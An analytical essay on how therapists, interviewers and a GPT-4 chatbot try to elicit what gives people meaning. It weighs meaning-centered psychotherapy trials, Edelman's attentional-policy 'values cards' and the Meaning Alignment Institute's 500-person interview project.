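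The fifth session is about limits, including death. Leaders ask whether patients still find meaning in their daily lives, whether they have ever felt that life was not worth living, and what they would consider a good death. Some say they want to die in their own bed, or without pain. At the end, the leaders introduce the Legacy Project, the largest of the tasks patients do outside the sessions. Patients might make a photo album or a video, mend a broken relationship, or do something they have always put off.

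The sixth session covers creative sources of meaning. Patients recall times when they showed courage, say whom they are responsible for, and name any unfinished business and what is keeping them from it. In the seventh session, they list three ways they feel connected with life through love, beauty or humour. In the eighth, they review their projects, and the leaders ask whether they understand their sources of meaning better, whether they can use them in daily life, and what they hope for.

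An article in Psychiatric Times explains that therapists also help when illness has cut a patient off from a source of meaning. For instance, a father who can no longer play ball with his son might sit with him and talk about the boy's hopes and fears. To find a good substitute, he has to work out what he valued about playing ball. Talking may do as well if he valued being close to his son, but not if he valued teaching him to throw.

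Irene can no longer cook for her family. When she thinks about the evening with the long division, she realises she was happy because her daughter was teaching her and she did not mind being slow. For her project, she asks her grandson, who is learning Spanish at school, to teach her ten words a day. By the last session, she can say that she loves learning from the children she helped to bring up, and letting them see what she does not know. The memory, the loss of cooking and the project led her to this answer, which is much more precise than "family".

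### How much the therapist contributes

Irene found her own words, but leaders often help patients find theirs. In the session with the man who had no close family, a woman said that she looked after the people in her life. The leader suggested the word "compassion" and told her that she had created a virtue. When she said that family roles are also a source of pain, the leader agreed, then reminded her that these roles belong under the experiential heading. Leaders are also trained to point out "meaning shifts", the moments when patients begin to use the therapy's vocabulary and ideas.

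This makes sense in a course meant to teach people a way of coping, but it makes the patients' statements harder to interpret. A patient who calls her nursing a "creative source of meaning" may have discovered something about herself or may simply have learned what the course taught.

A therapist who accepts Frankl's premise that life never loses its meaning would also have trouble believing a patient who says that nothing gives his life meaning. The therapist would assume that the patient had lost touch with it and would keep looking. This may help someone whom illness has made despondent. But Schnell's existentially indifferent people, who score low on nearly every source of meaning without being in crisis, may be describing themselves accurately.

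### The trials

Most of the trials compare meaning-centered sessions with supportive therapy, in which patients also meet regularly with a therapist but talk about coping with the illness. *The Present State of Existential Interventions Within Palliative Care* (2022) describes the first of these trials, in which Breitbart's team randomly assigned 90 patients to meaning-centered or supportive groups. Spiritual well-being, measured with a questionnaire about meaning, peace and faith, improved more in the meaning-centered groups. But only 55 patients finished the eight-week program, and 38 completed the follow-up two months later.

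A larger trial of the group version also lost many of its 253 patients. Eighty-one never came to a session, mostly because of scheduling conflicts or worsening health. Only 127 completed the assessment after treatment, and 102 completed the one two months later. Among patients who attended at least three sessions, those in the meaning-centered groups improved more on every measure except anxiety. When the researchers included everyone and made no statistical adjustments, the advantage remained for quality of life, depression and hopelessness. The advantage for spiritual well-being, one of the two main outcomes, was no longer statistically significant.

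Spiritual well-being rose by 0.54 in the meaning-centered groups and by 0.17 in the supportive ones, measured in Cohen's *d*. This divides a difference between averages by the spread of the scores, and 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 moderate. However, the meaning-centered patients started with a lower average score, 29.6 against 33.8, and were still slightly behind after treatment, at 34.0 against 35.5. People who start with unusually low scores tend to move back towards the average anyway, and they have more room to improve. The researchers used models that allow for different starting points, but acknowledged that the imbalance might still have affected the results.

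The individual version of meaning-centered psychotherapy is easier to fit around hospital appointments. *Pilot Randomized Controlled Trial of Individual Meaning-Centered Psychotherapy* (Breitbart, Poppito and colleagues, 2012) compared it with massage, chosen to give both groups similar time and attention, in 120 patients. Those who had the therapy did better on spiritual well-being and quality of life immediately afterwards, but two months later the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

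*Individual meaning-centered psychotherapy for the treatment of psychological and existential distress* (Breitbart, Pessin and colleagues, 2018) reports the main trial of individual therapy, which followed 321 patients for 16 weeks. This trial is the most informative because it compared meaning-centered therapy with both supportive therapy and enhanced usual care alone. Compared with usual care, meaning-centered therapy improved five of the seven outcomes, including sense of meaning, anxiety and the desire for a hastened death, with effects between 0.1 and 0.34. Compared with supportive therapy, it did better only on quality of life and sense of meaning, with an effect of 0.19. With an effect of that size, a random patient from the meaning-centered group would do better than a random patient from the supportive therapy group about 55% of the time.

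*Randomized Controlled Trial of the Meaning‐Making Intervention (MMi)* (Henry, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports more discouraging results for a shorter therapy. The trial recruited 239 people in Montreal who had recently learned that they had advanced cancer. One group had three or four weekly sessions in which they drew a "lifeline" of their past, present and future, compared the cancer with earlier hardships, and reconsidered their goals. Another group met with empathic listeners, who had no professional background in health care and did not bring up meaning. A third group received usual care. The groups did not differ significantly in sense of meaning or any other outcome two, four or six months after patients entered the trial.

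The Montreal result does not refute the longer therapy. Patients had about half as many sessions, and many may not have been distressed enough to benefit. The trial also recruited fewer than the 471 people planned. On the meaning scale, the therapy group scored an estimated 0.05 points higher than the group with listeners, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.36 to 1.46. The standard deviation was about four points, so the effect of 0.19 standard deviations in Breitbart's individual trial would be about 0.8 points here, which this trial could easily have missed.

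Meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials, also disagree. Kim, Nam and Hwang (2024), in *Effect of Meaning-in-Life Interventions for Advanced Cancer Patients*, pooled five trials with 718 patients and found no significant effect on spiritual well-being, depression or anxiety. *Spiritual Care in Serious Illness* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which meaning-centered treatments improved meaning in life, with smaller gains in quality of life, spiritual well-being and anxiety. The safest reading is that the full course probably gives patients a slightly stronger sense of meaning than supportive therapy does, but it is uncertain whether it improves mood more. This may not hold for all patients, since the main trials had mostly White patients.

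### Attention, company or meaning

Weekly attention from a kind professional could explain some of the gains over usual care, but it is a weaker explanation for the gains over supportive therapy, where patients get attention too. In the trial with 253 patients, participants rated the meaning-centered and supportive groups about equally for support from other patients and for talking about their feelings, but said that the meaning-centered groups focused much more on finding meaning.

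That leaves several explanations for the difference. Each group leader in that trial delivered only one of the treatments, so some of the advantage may have come from the leaders. The treatments also differed in more than one way. In a Dutch trial with cancer survivors, for example, the supportive groups discussed medical tests, body image and problems at work, according to *Long‐term efficacy of meaning‐centered group psychotherapy for cancer survivors*. Patients in such groups do not plan a project or spend an evening on what a good death would be, and either activity could help even if a patient learns nothing new about what matters to her. People who have just spent eight weeks hearing that life always has meaning may also feel they ought to report more of it on a questionnaire.

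In Montreal, patients who met with a trained listener did as well as those in therapy, and more of them were still answering questionnaires after six months (79%, compared with 64% of the therapy group). At least for a short course, a trained listener who never raises the subject of meaning may be as helpful as therapy.

### Helping a patient and being right about her

All of these trials measured whether the sessions made patients feel better, not whether the sessions correctly identified patients' sources of meaning. The meaning scale used in Montreal has eight items, such as whether the person feels peaceful and has a reason for living. Irene could give "I have a reason for living" the highest mark without saying or even knowing what the reason is.

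A person can be helped by a mistaken description of her source of meaning and hurt by an accurate one. Suppose a leader had told Irene that her source of meaning was caring for others. This fits the school kitchen, and she might have liked hearing it, felt calmer for months, and never asked her grandson for lessons. An accurate description might have made her realise that she had always wanted the education her father refused her, and that there was no longer time for it. Her scores would then have fallen because she understood herself better.

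Feeling better after the sessions does not show that a patient has identified what she really cares about. According to the therapy's theory, a stronger sense of meaning reduces despair, but a patient can gain that sense without a correct account of where it comes from. The sessions' small advantage over supportive therapy may come from putting patients back in touch with what they care about, but there are several other possible explanations. To test this one, researchers would need to record what each patient says her sources of meaning are, check those statements against something other than her mood, and see whether patients with more accurate statements improve more.

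Breitbart's team wanted to relieve despair, so the therapy has worked if a patient dies less afraid, even if her description of herself wasn't exact. The Legacy Projects may be the best evidence of whether such a description is accurate, because these patients have little time and energy, and how they use them is harder to fake than a rating. Irene's therapist and group encouraged her to take up Spanish, so her first lessons prove little. It would be stronger evidence if she were still learning her ten words a day a month after the last session, when nobody from the group was going to ask.

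## Interviews about what a person pays attention to

Irene worked out what she loved about her family by going back over one evening at the kitchen table. Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute has built an interview around memories like hers. The interviewer asks people what they were paying attention to, rather than having them choose from a list of values. In a conversation with Spencer Greenberg, Edelman distinguished values from goals, norms and slogans. He teaches the interview in an online course called Values-Based Data Science & Design because he wants designers to find out whether the things they make leave room for what people find meaningful.

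### Choosing a breakfast

Edelman introduces the idea with the example of buying the next day's breakfast at the supermarket. He considers each item's price, because money is tight that month, and how filling it is, because he finds it easier to work when he's full. He also considers whether he would feel healthy after eating it, and whether the taste would pull him out of his morning routine into a reverie. Somebody following him could guess at some of this from where he looks and what he puts back.

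Edelman calls these four considerations attentional policies, meaning things a person regularly attends to when making a certain kind of choice. They are policies in the same sense as taking the rubbish out on Tuesdays, since nobody weighs the costs and benefits of that each week. Edelman decided years ago that he cares how food makes him feel, whereas cost may have become a consideration only when he remembered his bank balance at the door.

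To sort the four, he asks of each whether his life would seem diminished if he never attended to it. He thinks he could do without attending to cost or to how filling his breakfast is, but a life in which he never noticed how his food tasted, or how he felt after eating it, would seem lesser to him. Attending to taste is therefore constitutive, meaning he does it as part of living well, while attending to cost is instrumental, because he does it only to get through the month. Edelman counts only constitutive policies as values, which he also calls "sources of meaning".

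The same consideration can be a source of meaning for one person and not for another. A woman who grew up poor and takes pride in wasting nothing might feel that she had lost part of herself if she stopped looking at prices. An interviewer therefore can't sort a person's list for them.

### From a bicycle ride to a card

In this procedure, a person recalls a particular time that felt meaningful and lists everything they attended to. They then set aside whatever they attended to only to get a result, and see which of the remaining items belong together. Edelman demonstrates this with his own fast rides through Berlin. He has to watch for the next turning, and for the position and speed of the cars so that they don't hit him. He also notices the trees and streetlights blurring past, the tunnel of space that opens up around him, the speed and intensity of his impressions, the faces he glimpses,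 and the overview he gets by crossing the city so quickly. The turnings and the cars matter for getting home, but the other items make the ride meaningful.

Related items go on a values card, a short record of one value with a title, a summary and the attentional policies. Edelman expects a list like this one to fill several cards. For example, the blur and the tunnel might go on a card about speed, and the faces and the overview on one about getting to know a city. Neither card has to mention bicycles, since people can pay attention in the same way during different activities.

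One of the course's guides, *writing out a value*, recommends naming the context first, then what to attend to, then what is meaningful about doing so. The most common mistake, according to the guide, is vagueness. "Not having to worry about how I look" is too vague because it names only an obstacle, and the writer still has to work out how they can be once the worry is gone. Writers also need to check that they haven't described a goal. Something is probably a goal if attending to it only leads to the meaningful part, and probably a value if attending to it is already an instance of the meaningful part. For example, watching the cars helps Edelman arrive alive, whereas looking at the faces is itself a way of being in touch with the city.

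A finished card should also be clear to other people. Students on the course imagine giving it to someone planning a party for them, and ask whether that person would know what to arrange. The planner would need more than the card's title. The collection listed in the course's *Evaluate Values at Meaning Supplies* includes "expanding into the ugly" and "love my turtle", which probably remind their owners of something but wouldn't help someone else plan a party.

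When someone else conducts the interview, they take notes under three headings, for context, attention and meaning. The *VET Worksheet* has the interviewer read these notes back at each step and ask what fits and what to discard. It ends with three checks: whether the person will really try to approach such situations this way, whether one particular benefit is the main reason for doing so, and whether the moment would still have been meaningful if they had been in exactly the same situation but had not attended to this. The last check is the most useful, because people who have come to like a sentence can still see that the moment would have been just as good without what it describes. One weakness of the worksheet is that its prompt for the third column, "I get this feeling / result", encourages people to write down a goal.

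*New rules for VETing* describes how the course also turns the interview into a group game. One member of a team asks the questions while everyone writes the subject's words in the three columns. The first person to assemble a complete sentence interrupts and runs the final check. Using the subject's own words limits how much the team can add. But the game rewards speed, and after talking for half an hour, a subject may well accept a fluent sentence that is only roughly right.

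Dan's rye loaf shows what the method could add to an hour with the cards. His counsellor left him with "doing one thing well enough that I can tell the difference". Edelman's interviewer would take him back to the Sunday when the loaf came out as he wanted, and ask what he was attending to. Dan mentions the oven timer, the dough pushing back against his palms more than it had the week before, the smell just before the crust turns too dark, and the flour he must not get on the floor. He sets aside the timer and the floor, and after some crossing out his card reads:

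> **Telling by hand.** When I make something I have made many times before, I attend to:
> - differences I can feel between this one and the last
> - signs that it is about to go wrong, while I can still do something
> - changes small enough that I will know what they did

Dan can check the bakery against this card. Making 200 loaves by six in the morning would give him plenty of dough to feel, but no time to change one small thing and see what happened.

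### Three cards for honesty

A policy has to be specific to direct anyone's attention, so each meaning people give to "honesty" needs its own card. Klingefjord and colleagues illustrate this with three cards.

| Card | Summary | Some of what the person attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic Humility | match what I say to the evidence and be ready to change my mind | doubts that come from the limits of my methods; the difference between fact and speculation |
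| Honest Exchange | notice how the other person could misread me, and invite their view | precise phrasings; details that do justice to the subject; openings for the other person to speak |
| Embodied Authenticity | speak and act in line with who I am, even when it is hard | feelings of openness or constriction; words that clash with my sense of what is true |

If Ruth followed the first card at lunch with Dan, she would admit that all she knows about bakery rents comes from a cousin's failed café. If she followed the second, she would make sure Dan doesn't take "that rent is high" to mean "don't do it". If she followed the third, she would notice her throat tighten as she started to call the bakery a wonderful idea, and stop. None of the three cards covers the thought that friends owe each other unwelcome truths, so Ruth might need a fourth.

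One person can also hold several of these. In the course exercise *Two Types of*, students take a word, think of two contexts in which it could be somebody's value, and write a different attentional policy for each. Ruth might follow the second card at work and the third with friends.

At least one line on the printed cards fails Edelman's own standard. The Epistemic Humility card also lists the sense of purpose a person feels when refining a belief in light of counter-evidence. That feeling comes after the choice, so someone trying to live by the card could not use it to decide what to say. The line about doubts is much better, because Ruth can look for doubts before she speaks.

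### The argument behind the method

The fullest defence of all this comes from Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*. He wanted an alternative to revealed preference, the economists' practice of inferring what benefits people from what they choose. People choose things because of advertising, social pressure or a lack of anything better, and a record of their choices doesn't show which. His argument has four premises:

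1. What a person chooses depends on what they attend to.
2. What they attend to in a recurring kind of situation depends on policies they have adopted.
3. They adopted some of these policies because they judged that attending in this way is part of living well.
4. Those policies are their values, or in Edelman's other phrase their sources of meaning.

If all four are true, an interviewer who finds out what people attend to and why can find out what they value.

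To support the first premise, Edelman describes making a witty remark to colleagues. He picked it over his second-best joke, but his bigger choice came earlier, when he began looking for witty things to say. Kind or helpful remarks never came to mind, so he never rejected them. This seems right about how options arise, but it is less convincing about what happens next, because people can notice something and then ignore it. Ruth might notice both the ruinous rent and the fear in Dan's voice and still say what keeps lunch pleasant, in which case a list of what she noticed would make her look more honest than she was.

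The second premise rests on the scarcity of attention. Edelman would like to speak kindly, honestly and precisely while moving like a dancer, but he can't attend to everything at once. He argues that the policies people actually use have prevailed over competing ones, so they show more about a person than fine words do. But people acquire some habits of attention without choosing them. A man who grew up with a violent father may scan every room for signs of anger, regularly and in a definite context, without ever having decided to. In a June draft, Edelman (2021) concedes that people often choose their policies intuitively and unconsciously, which makes it hard to tell a chosen policy from an acquired habit. The argument may not need so strong a premise, though, because what matters is whether the man would stand by his way of attending now, and he would probably be glad to lose it.

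### Can people say what they attended to?

The interview depends on memory, often of a time the person has already singled out as meaningful. Edelman may remember imagining the taste of the muesli while shopping but forget that he took the box that was at eye level. Asking for meaningful items makes this problem worse, because people can name things that ought to make a bicycle ride meaningful whether or not they noticed them that day.

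Edelman has two checks for whether someone really has a policy. The interviewer can ask about recent occasions and the options the person noticed because of the policy, including those they didn't take. Someone who looks for chances to be vulnerable should be able to name several from the past few weeks. The interviewer can also ask when the policy doesn't apply. Edelman doesn't try to be vulnerable when he gives directions to a stranger, or with his father, and he thinks anyone who really has a policy will know its limits in this much detail.

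These questions are better than asking whether a sentence sounds right, because a person who is bluffing has to keep inventing particulars. Klingefjord and colleagues make a similar argument for their cards, that people learn what to attend to only by regularly living by a value. But a detailed answer can still be inaccurate. A novelist could write a convincing card for Ruth, and Ruth herself might remember noticing three openings for honesty at lunch when she thought of two of them on the bus home. The checks may also wrongly fail quiet people who do attend to what they say they do but have never had to describe it. Edelman admits that his method requires more introspection and articulacy than a record of purchases does.

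### How sharp the constitutive line is

Edelman illustrates the third premise with three policies. He watches the road to avoid crashing. He speaks carefully at work because his boss fires people who don't. And he has become more honest with friends after telling one of them about a struggle, which made the friendship closer and brought unexpected help. All three policies have benefits, but he treats the benefits of honesty as evidence that honesty is part of any friendship he would want to have. That claim is about what such a friendship consists of, while his reasons for the other two policies are about cause and effect.

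Edelman has several tests for whether a person values a policy of attention for itself or only for its result. An interviewer asks why the policy is wise, and notes whether the reasons all lead to one result or vary widely. She then asks the person to imagine that those reasons no longer hold. Edelman, for example, began to hire people who were excited by the same long-term trends as he was, and found that his teams seemed likelier to stay together. He says he would keep hiring this way even if it didn't have that effect. The interviewer can also ask whether the person would let an imaginary clone pay attention for them. Edelman would presumably let a clone watch the road, but not let it confide in his friends. Finally, she asks whether the person keeps some attention on the result to check that the policy is working.

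Edelman reports that these signs almost always coincide, but gives no figures, and they can conflict. Suppose a woman runs every morning because it helps her sleep, lifts her mood and clears her head. Her reasons are varied and she doesn't monitor any of them, but if a pill had the same effects, she would take it and stay in bed. The signs can also agree and still mislead. A nurse on a cancer ward attends to her patients' pain only to relieve it. She checks every few minutes whether it is easing, and she would be delighted if a machine could do the job. By Edelman's tests, her attention to pain looks instrumental, but relieving pain may be what she finds worth doing with her life.

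In the early draft *Two Things Oft Called Values*, on the course's website, Edelman himself doubts that instrumental and intrinsic values can be systematically separated. He gives the example of a man who is honest with a friend on Monday to clear the air, notices many unexpected benefits, and by Tuesday can't imagine a good life without honesty between friends. The draft describes this as a move from a focused purpose to diffuse benefits that the man doesn't track. The June 2021 draft pictures the reasons for an instrumental policy as a chain, which fails if one link does, and the reasons for the other kind as a star, where losing one point makes little difference.

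The star describes the runner's reasons perfectly, which is presumably why the later idea of a constitutive judgement is an improvement. "Honesty is part of friendship" and "honesty will get me some help" are different thoughts, but a person can have both at once and may not know which one sustains the policy. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that the distinction is vague. An interviewer can manage this by recording doubtful items as doubtful, but a card has no space for them.

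### What does not fit on a card

In *Two Things Oft Called Values*, Edelman gives the first two counterexamples to his fourth premise. Brenda is drinking her morning tea when she sees the bird at the feeder as a fellow explorer of what it is like to be alive. She finds this profoundly meaningful but has no idea how to do it again, so she has no attentional policy. Carla would say that being vulnerable with friends is good for her in all sorts of ways, but she is so used to it that she doesn't attend to it, so it isn't an attentional policy either.

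Edelman replies that Brenda will in time learn to live out what began as a passing experience. Carla no longer has to attend to being vulnerable, but other people do, so a survey of many people's policies will pick it up. That is enough for a designer who wants to know what matters to users in general, but Carla still would not get a card. The June draft accepts this consequence and describes meaning as the part of wisdom that still needs attention. This may be true of the feeling of meaning, but it seems false of what people care about, because a couple who after forty years are kind to each other without thinking have not stopped caring about kindness.

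Commitments are harder to fit on a card. Suppose Ruth has promised her mother, Irene, that she will not let her die in hospital. A card could list moments when Ruth can be someone who keeps her word, but that leaves out both Irene and what Ruth promised her. The promise binds Ruth to do one particular thing, whatever she is attending to. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives keeping promises as an example of a norm, a shared rule or expectation that guides behaviour, rather than a value. This is a reasonable way to classify the general rule, but Ruth would not describe herself as following a rule, because her reason is that she promised her mother.

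Faith causes a different problem. Klingefjord and colleagues report that a Christian woman who took part in the chatbot version of the interview received a card about helping people follow their religious beliefs, and accepted it only when it applied to fellow Christians. She cared that her religion is true, but the card would have suited a Buddhist equally well.

Loyalty to particular people is the most serious omission, because most people mention it first when asked what gives their life meaning. Edelman invents a character, Janet, who takes a job at Soulcrushingjobs.com because it is the only way to feed her children, and who adds that she believes in taking responsibility for her family. He would look at how she searched. If she was looking for ways to take responsibility, she would have considered many of them, and the job would express her values. If she was looking for any job that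 would feed the children, her choice mainly shows that she was in a tough situation.

He is right that Janet doesn't prefer this job in any sense that should please her employer. But she may care more about those children having enough to eat than about anything else. She watches closely whether they do, and she would happily send a clone to work her shifts. All the tests count against her. They would accept reading to the children at bedtime, which she'd never leave to a clone, so they would record her love for them only as a liking for certain ways of spending time with them.

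Edelman's remarks to Greenberg about having a spouse suggest the reply that people care about the ways of relating that a life companion makes possible. That is surely part of what they care about, but Janet also cares about her particular children. She would be distraught if they were swapped for two others who enjoyed the same stories, even though her card would be just as accurate.

### Thick models of value

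Edelman and colleagues restate the theory as one example of what they call thick models of value. They criticise two common ways that AI systems and institutions keep track of what people want. One is to record preferences, which rank options without showing the reasons for the ranking. If a person puts career before family, the ranking doesn't show whether she is ambitious or under pressure. The other is to write values down as ordinary text, such as an instruction that an AI should be helpful. Because any text is allowed, people can write slogans as easily as values, and nobody can be sure how to apply an instruction when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam.

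A thick model limits what counts as a value without specifying which values are good, much as grammar limits what counts as a sentence without specifying what people should say. Edelman and colleagues describe several ways to do this, including restricting what values are about or how people write them down, tying values to real situations and practices, testing whether they hold up from many points of view, and requiring each new value to improve on an old one. Attentional policies mainly restrict what values are about or how people write them down. If someone asks an AI assistant for help with healthy living, the assistant might find out that she attends to vitality and joy in moving about, and stop suggesting ways to improve her blood tests.

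This gives a better reason for the strict format than the course does. A card that accepted anything would soon fill up with slogans, and keeping them out may justify losing Ruth's promise. Edelman and colleagues also complain that free text makes it hard to tell what users would have said themselves from what they merely accepted from a system. But a strict format doesn't solve that problem, because a system's suggestion about "sensations of openness" fits on a card as well as something Ruth thought of herself.

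### Whether anyone has watched

Edelman began with an observer who watches a shopper's eyes, and the June draft states that attentional policies are verifiable. It proposes checking them by putting people in the relevant context and seeing what they attend to or which options they find. Edelman adds that purchases and clicks might show whether someone shops by price or by quality, and that someone widely known for being witty probably looks for witty things to say.

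None of the three works reports carrying out any of these proposed tests. The August 2021 paper was meant to include an interview transcript, but the appendix contains only the words "to be done". Klingefjord and colleagues later asked participants whether their cards expressed what they cared about, which measures endorsement rather than attention. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models in general as "still mostly theoretical", and list as an open question whether values collected this way can reliably guide an AI agent as its users would want.

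A small test of whether the cards predict behavior would not be difficult to run. Researchers could have 50 shoppers write cards about how they choose food, then film what each of them looks at, picks up and buys over the following month. Judges who didn't know the shoppers would try to match the cards to the films. If the judges did much better than chance, that would show the cards can predict behavior, at least in grocery shopping.

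The judges would learn less from the films about which policies are constitutive. A man who stands for a long time in front of the marmalade may be working out the price per gram or imagining the taste. Even if he is imagining the taste, the film wouldn't show whether his life would seem lesser without it. Edelman concedes that this kind of information is "much harder to verify" than a purchase. The researchers would still have to ask the man and decide whether to believe him.

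## A chatbot that interviewed 500 Americans about values

Edelman's interview needs someone who knows the method and has time to question people one at a time. To interview hundreds of people, the Meaning Alignment Institute gave that job in 2023 to a chatbot running on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model. The institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* (2023) describes the project, which OpenAI funded with a grant. The institute wanted values that a company could train a chatbot to follow, and this aim shaped the interviewer's questions.

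### What the participants did

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched them to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three messages that somebody might send to ChatGPT:

- **Abortion:** a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do.
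- **Parenting:** a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer.
- **Weapons:** someone asks what weapons the rioters of January 6th used.

Participants wrote down what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. The chatbot then questioned them about their answer until it could put a single value on a card. Afterwards they voted on whether some people's values were wiser than others' and filled in a survey. The median time for all of this was 15 minutes, which is reasonable for one value, since la Cour and Schnell's hour leaves only about ten minutes for each of the five cards.

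### Getting past the first answer

Most people begin with a goal, a rule or a slogan. Klingefjord and colleagues gave the chatbot four ways to move from that first answer to what the person pays attention to. Suppose Walt, a retired bus driver, picks the parenting message and types, "Take the computer away until the homework's done."

| Line of questioning | When the chatbot uses it | What it might ask Walt |
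|---|---|---|
| Similar choices | usually at the start | When you've had to get a child to do something, what did you pay attention to? |
| Underlying good | after a rule or a slogan | What good thing is that rule there to make possible? |
| Personal history | when the person can't answer | Can you remember a time when you lived by this? |
| Role models | when no story comes to mind | Is there someone you admire for this? What would they look out for? |

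Walt has no children and doesn't know what he would pay attention to. When the chatbot asks what the rule is good for, he says that a boy who gets through something dull finds out that he can. He can't think of a story of his own, but he admires his father, who used to sit across the table with a newspaper while Walt did his sums and looked up only when the pencil stopped. The conversation has moved from taking the computer away to keeping a child company and noticing when he gets stuck, which is specific enough to go on a card.

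The chatbot has instructions to check that the policies are constitutive before the card is written. Walt would pass if he thought a father should sit there even with a boy who always finished his homework. GPT-4 then writes the card using a separate prompt. The participant can ask for changes until satisfied, and then moves on.

According to the paper's appendix, after GPT-4 wrote a card from a participant's conversation, the software looked for a similar card from an earlier participant. If GPT-4 classified the two as recording the same value, the new participant saw the earlier card and said how well it represented them. The trial ended with 85 distinct cards, so if it ran as the appendix describes, roughly 400 people were given a card that GPT-4 had first written for somebody else.

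### One interview, question by question

Klingefjord and colleagues published one interview in full, with the woman who would accept her card only for fellow Christians. They had a language model rate how ideological each first message about abortion was, and hers rated highest. She wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred to God, and that an abortion would be murder.

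The chatbot restated this and asked about a time when she had made a decision based on these values. She replied with the commandment against killing instead of describing a decision. The chatbot then asked for a difficult decision in which her faith had guided her. She wrote that she had once thought she was pregnant. She was in college and already a Christian, and she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself.

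A list of values would not have drawn that out of her. In two questions, she went from saying what God forbids to describing a time she was ready to do it. But the chatbot had asked for a time her faith had guided her, and a good interviewer would have asked why she told a story in which it had not.

The chatbot asked what she pays attention to when she thinks about that time. She said that she had matured in her faith and was no longer pro-choice. Edelman wants to know what people attend to while they are choosing, but the question had drifted, and she was describing what strikes her when she looks back. When the chatbot pressed for details, she wrote that she thinks of how others would feel, that she had been scared and worried, and that she had not fully considered the outcome. The chatbot concluded that she makes decisions by reflecting on the full outcomes of her actions, though she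 had just said that she hadn't done so. She may well have learned to since, but she hadn't told the chatbot that.

The chatbot then asked whether attending to these things helped her towards the right path. She said it would, if she remembered to look to the Bible. It next asked whether consulting the Bible helped her feel more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values, and she said yes to both in almost the same words. This is the closest the interview comes to checking that a policy is constitutive, but it is a poor check because hardly anyone who turns to the Bible for guidance would answer no. Feeling confident is also a result of consulting the Bible, so her yes suggests, if anything, that the policy is instrumental. The final question on the worksheet from Edelman's course, whether the moment would have been just as meaningful without this, would have been a much better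 check.

The card was called "Religious Adherence", and its summary was that ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs. It listed situations where those beliefs guide decisions, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not adhering to them. The woman had never mentioned loyalty or blessing, so either GPT-4 added them or they came with another participant's card. The card omitted her fear, her change of mind and her thought for how others would feel. GPT-4 could have written nearly the same card from her first message alone.

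One participant approved her card on the condition that the user was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. Participants are supposed to be able to edit the card at this point, but the chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with all users. She again refused to approve it without the condition. The chatbot then said the purpose was to learn how ChatGPT should interact with her specifically, and asked whether the card was accurate for that. She said yes, but only with fellow Christians. The chatbot thanked her and ended the interview without offering a changed card.

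The chatbot told her the wrong purpose. The institute was collecting values for a model that everyone would use, so her last answer was to a question the institute was not asking. Klingefjord and colleagues nevertheless present the interview as one that uncovered her constitutive attentional policies. Hers was a hard case. Walt's imaginary interview went better, and the other real ones may have too.

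### What the participants reported

Of the participants, 97% reached a card, including people who had started from "Abortion is murder". That figure presumably includes the woman's interview, so it measures how often interviews ended with a card, not how often the card was right.

Participants answered the question "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" on a scale from 1 to 5, and 89.1% chose 4 or 5, which counted as feeling well represented. The question covers both a person's own card and the other people's cards they voted for, so someone who was lukewarm about her own card but loved another she had voted for could honestly answer 4.

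Participants also had a practical reason to approve their cards, since approval took them to the next step. Most people paid for a short task would not argue with the interviewer three times, as the Christian woman did, so her objections are more informative than many of the approvals.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, published in October 2023, adds that 71% of participants said the process clarified their thinking. Republicans reported this more often than Democrats and endorsed their values more strongly. The institute also reports that people thought the cards represented what they cared about better than their own first answers had. Taylor might call that a gain, but a first answer typed in a few seconds is easy to improve on, and people may prefer a well-written paragraph about themselves for reasons other than accuracy. The institute acknowledges that participants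 were judging only the process. Nobody had used a chatbot trained on the results, and the institute expects satisfaction to fall when people see consequences they dislike.

Whether participants felt represented was also unrelated to how ideological their first messages were. Klingefjord and colleagues measured this by having a language model score each message from 1 to 5 for repeating political slogans, passing strong judgment on other people's lives and trying to persuade the reader. They had thought committed partisans might feel the chatbot was trying to convert them. Apparently most did not, which counts in the chatbot's favour, because an interviewer that annoyed everyone who held firm views would be useless on a subject like abortion. But the result is weak evidence that the cards were accurate. When nearly nine in ten people agree, their answers vary too little to correlate much with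 anything, and a chatbot that flattered partisans and moderates equally would have produced the same result.

### The comparison with Pol.is

Pol.is is an online tool where people write short comments and vote on one another's. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, used it in 2023 to let members of the public propose and vote on principles for an AI model. Klingefjord and colleagues ran two Pol.is exercises, each with 300 people representative of the United States. The first copied Anthropic's exercise. It invited people to help pick rules for a chatbot and started with 25 of the original comments. The second asked how ChatGPT should answer the girl considering an abortion, and its 25 starting comments were first messages from the institute's interviews.

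The chatbot scored higher than Pol.is on every question that Klingefjord and colleagues considered relevant, including whether people's submissions captured what they cared about and whether they trusted the process. This is unsurprising, because someone who only votes on Pol.is writes nothing that could express what they care about, whereas everyone in the trial spent several minutes answering questions about themselves and had a card at the end. In the abortion exercise, Pol.is users were also voting on the kind of first answer that the interview was designed to get beyond.

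A government or a company can learn from the comparison which of two existing tools people like better, but not why. The attentional policies may have made the difference, but so may the privacy of the conversation, the follow-up questions or the pleasure of reading about oneself. A control equivalent to the supportive therapy in Breitbart's trials would be a chatbot that asks friendly questions for just as long and then writes an ordinary paragraph about what the person cares about.

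The cards are clearly more precise than the statements that won support in Anthropic's exercise, which included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Even the "Religious Adherence" card gives a chatbot more guidance than these.

### Values for a chatbot, values for a life

People can want things from a chatbot that they would not want from themselves. If Dan asked ChatGPT about his bakery, Ruth would want it to check the rent against his likely sales and tell him bluntly that the plan would ruin him. She wouldn't want it to confess to jealousy. As his friend, she cares more about letting him see what she is feeling, and an interview about how ChatGPT should advise Dan might never reveal that.

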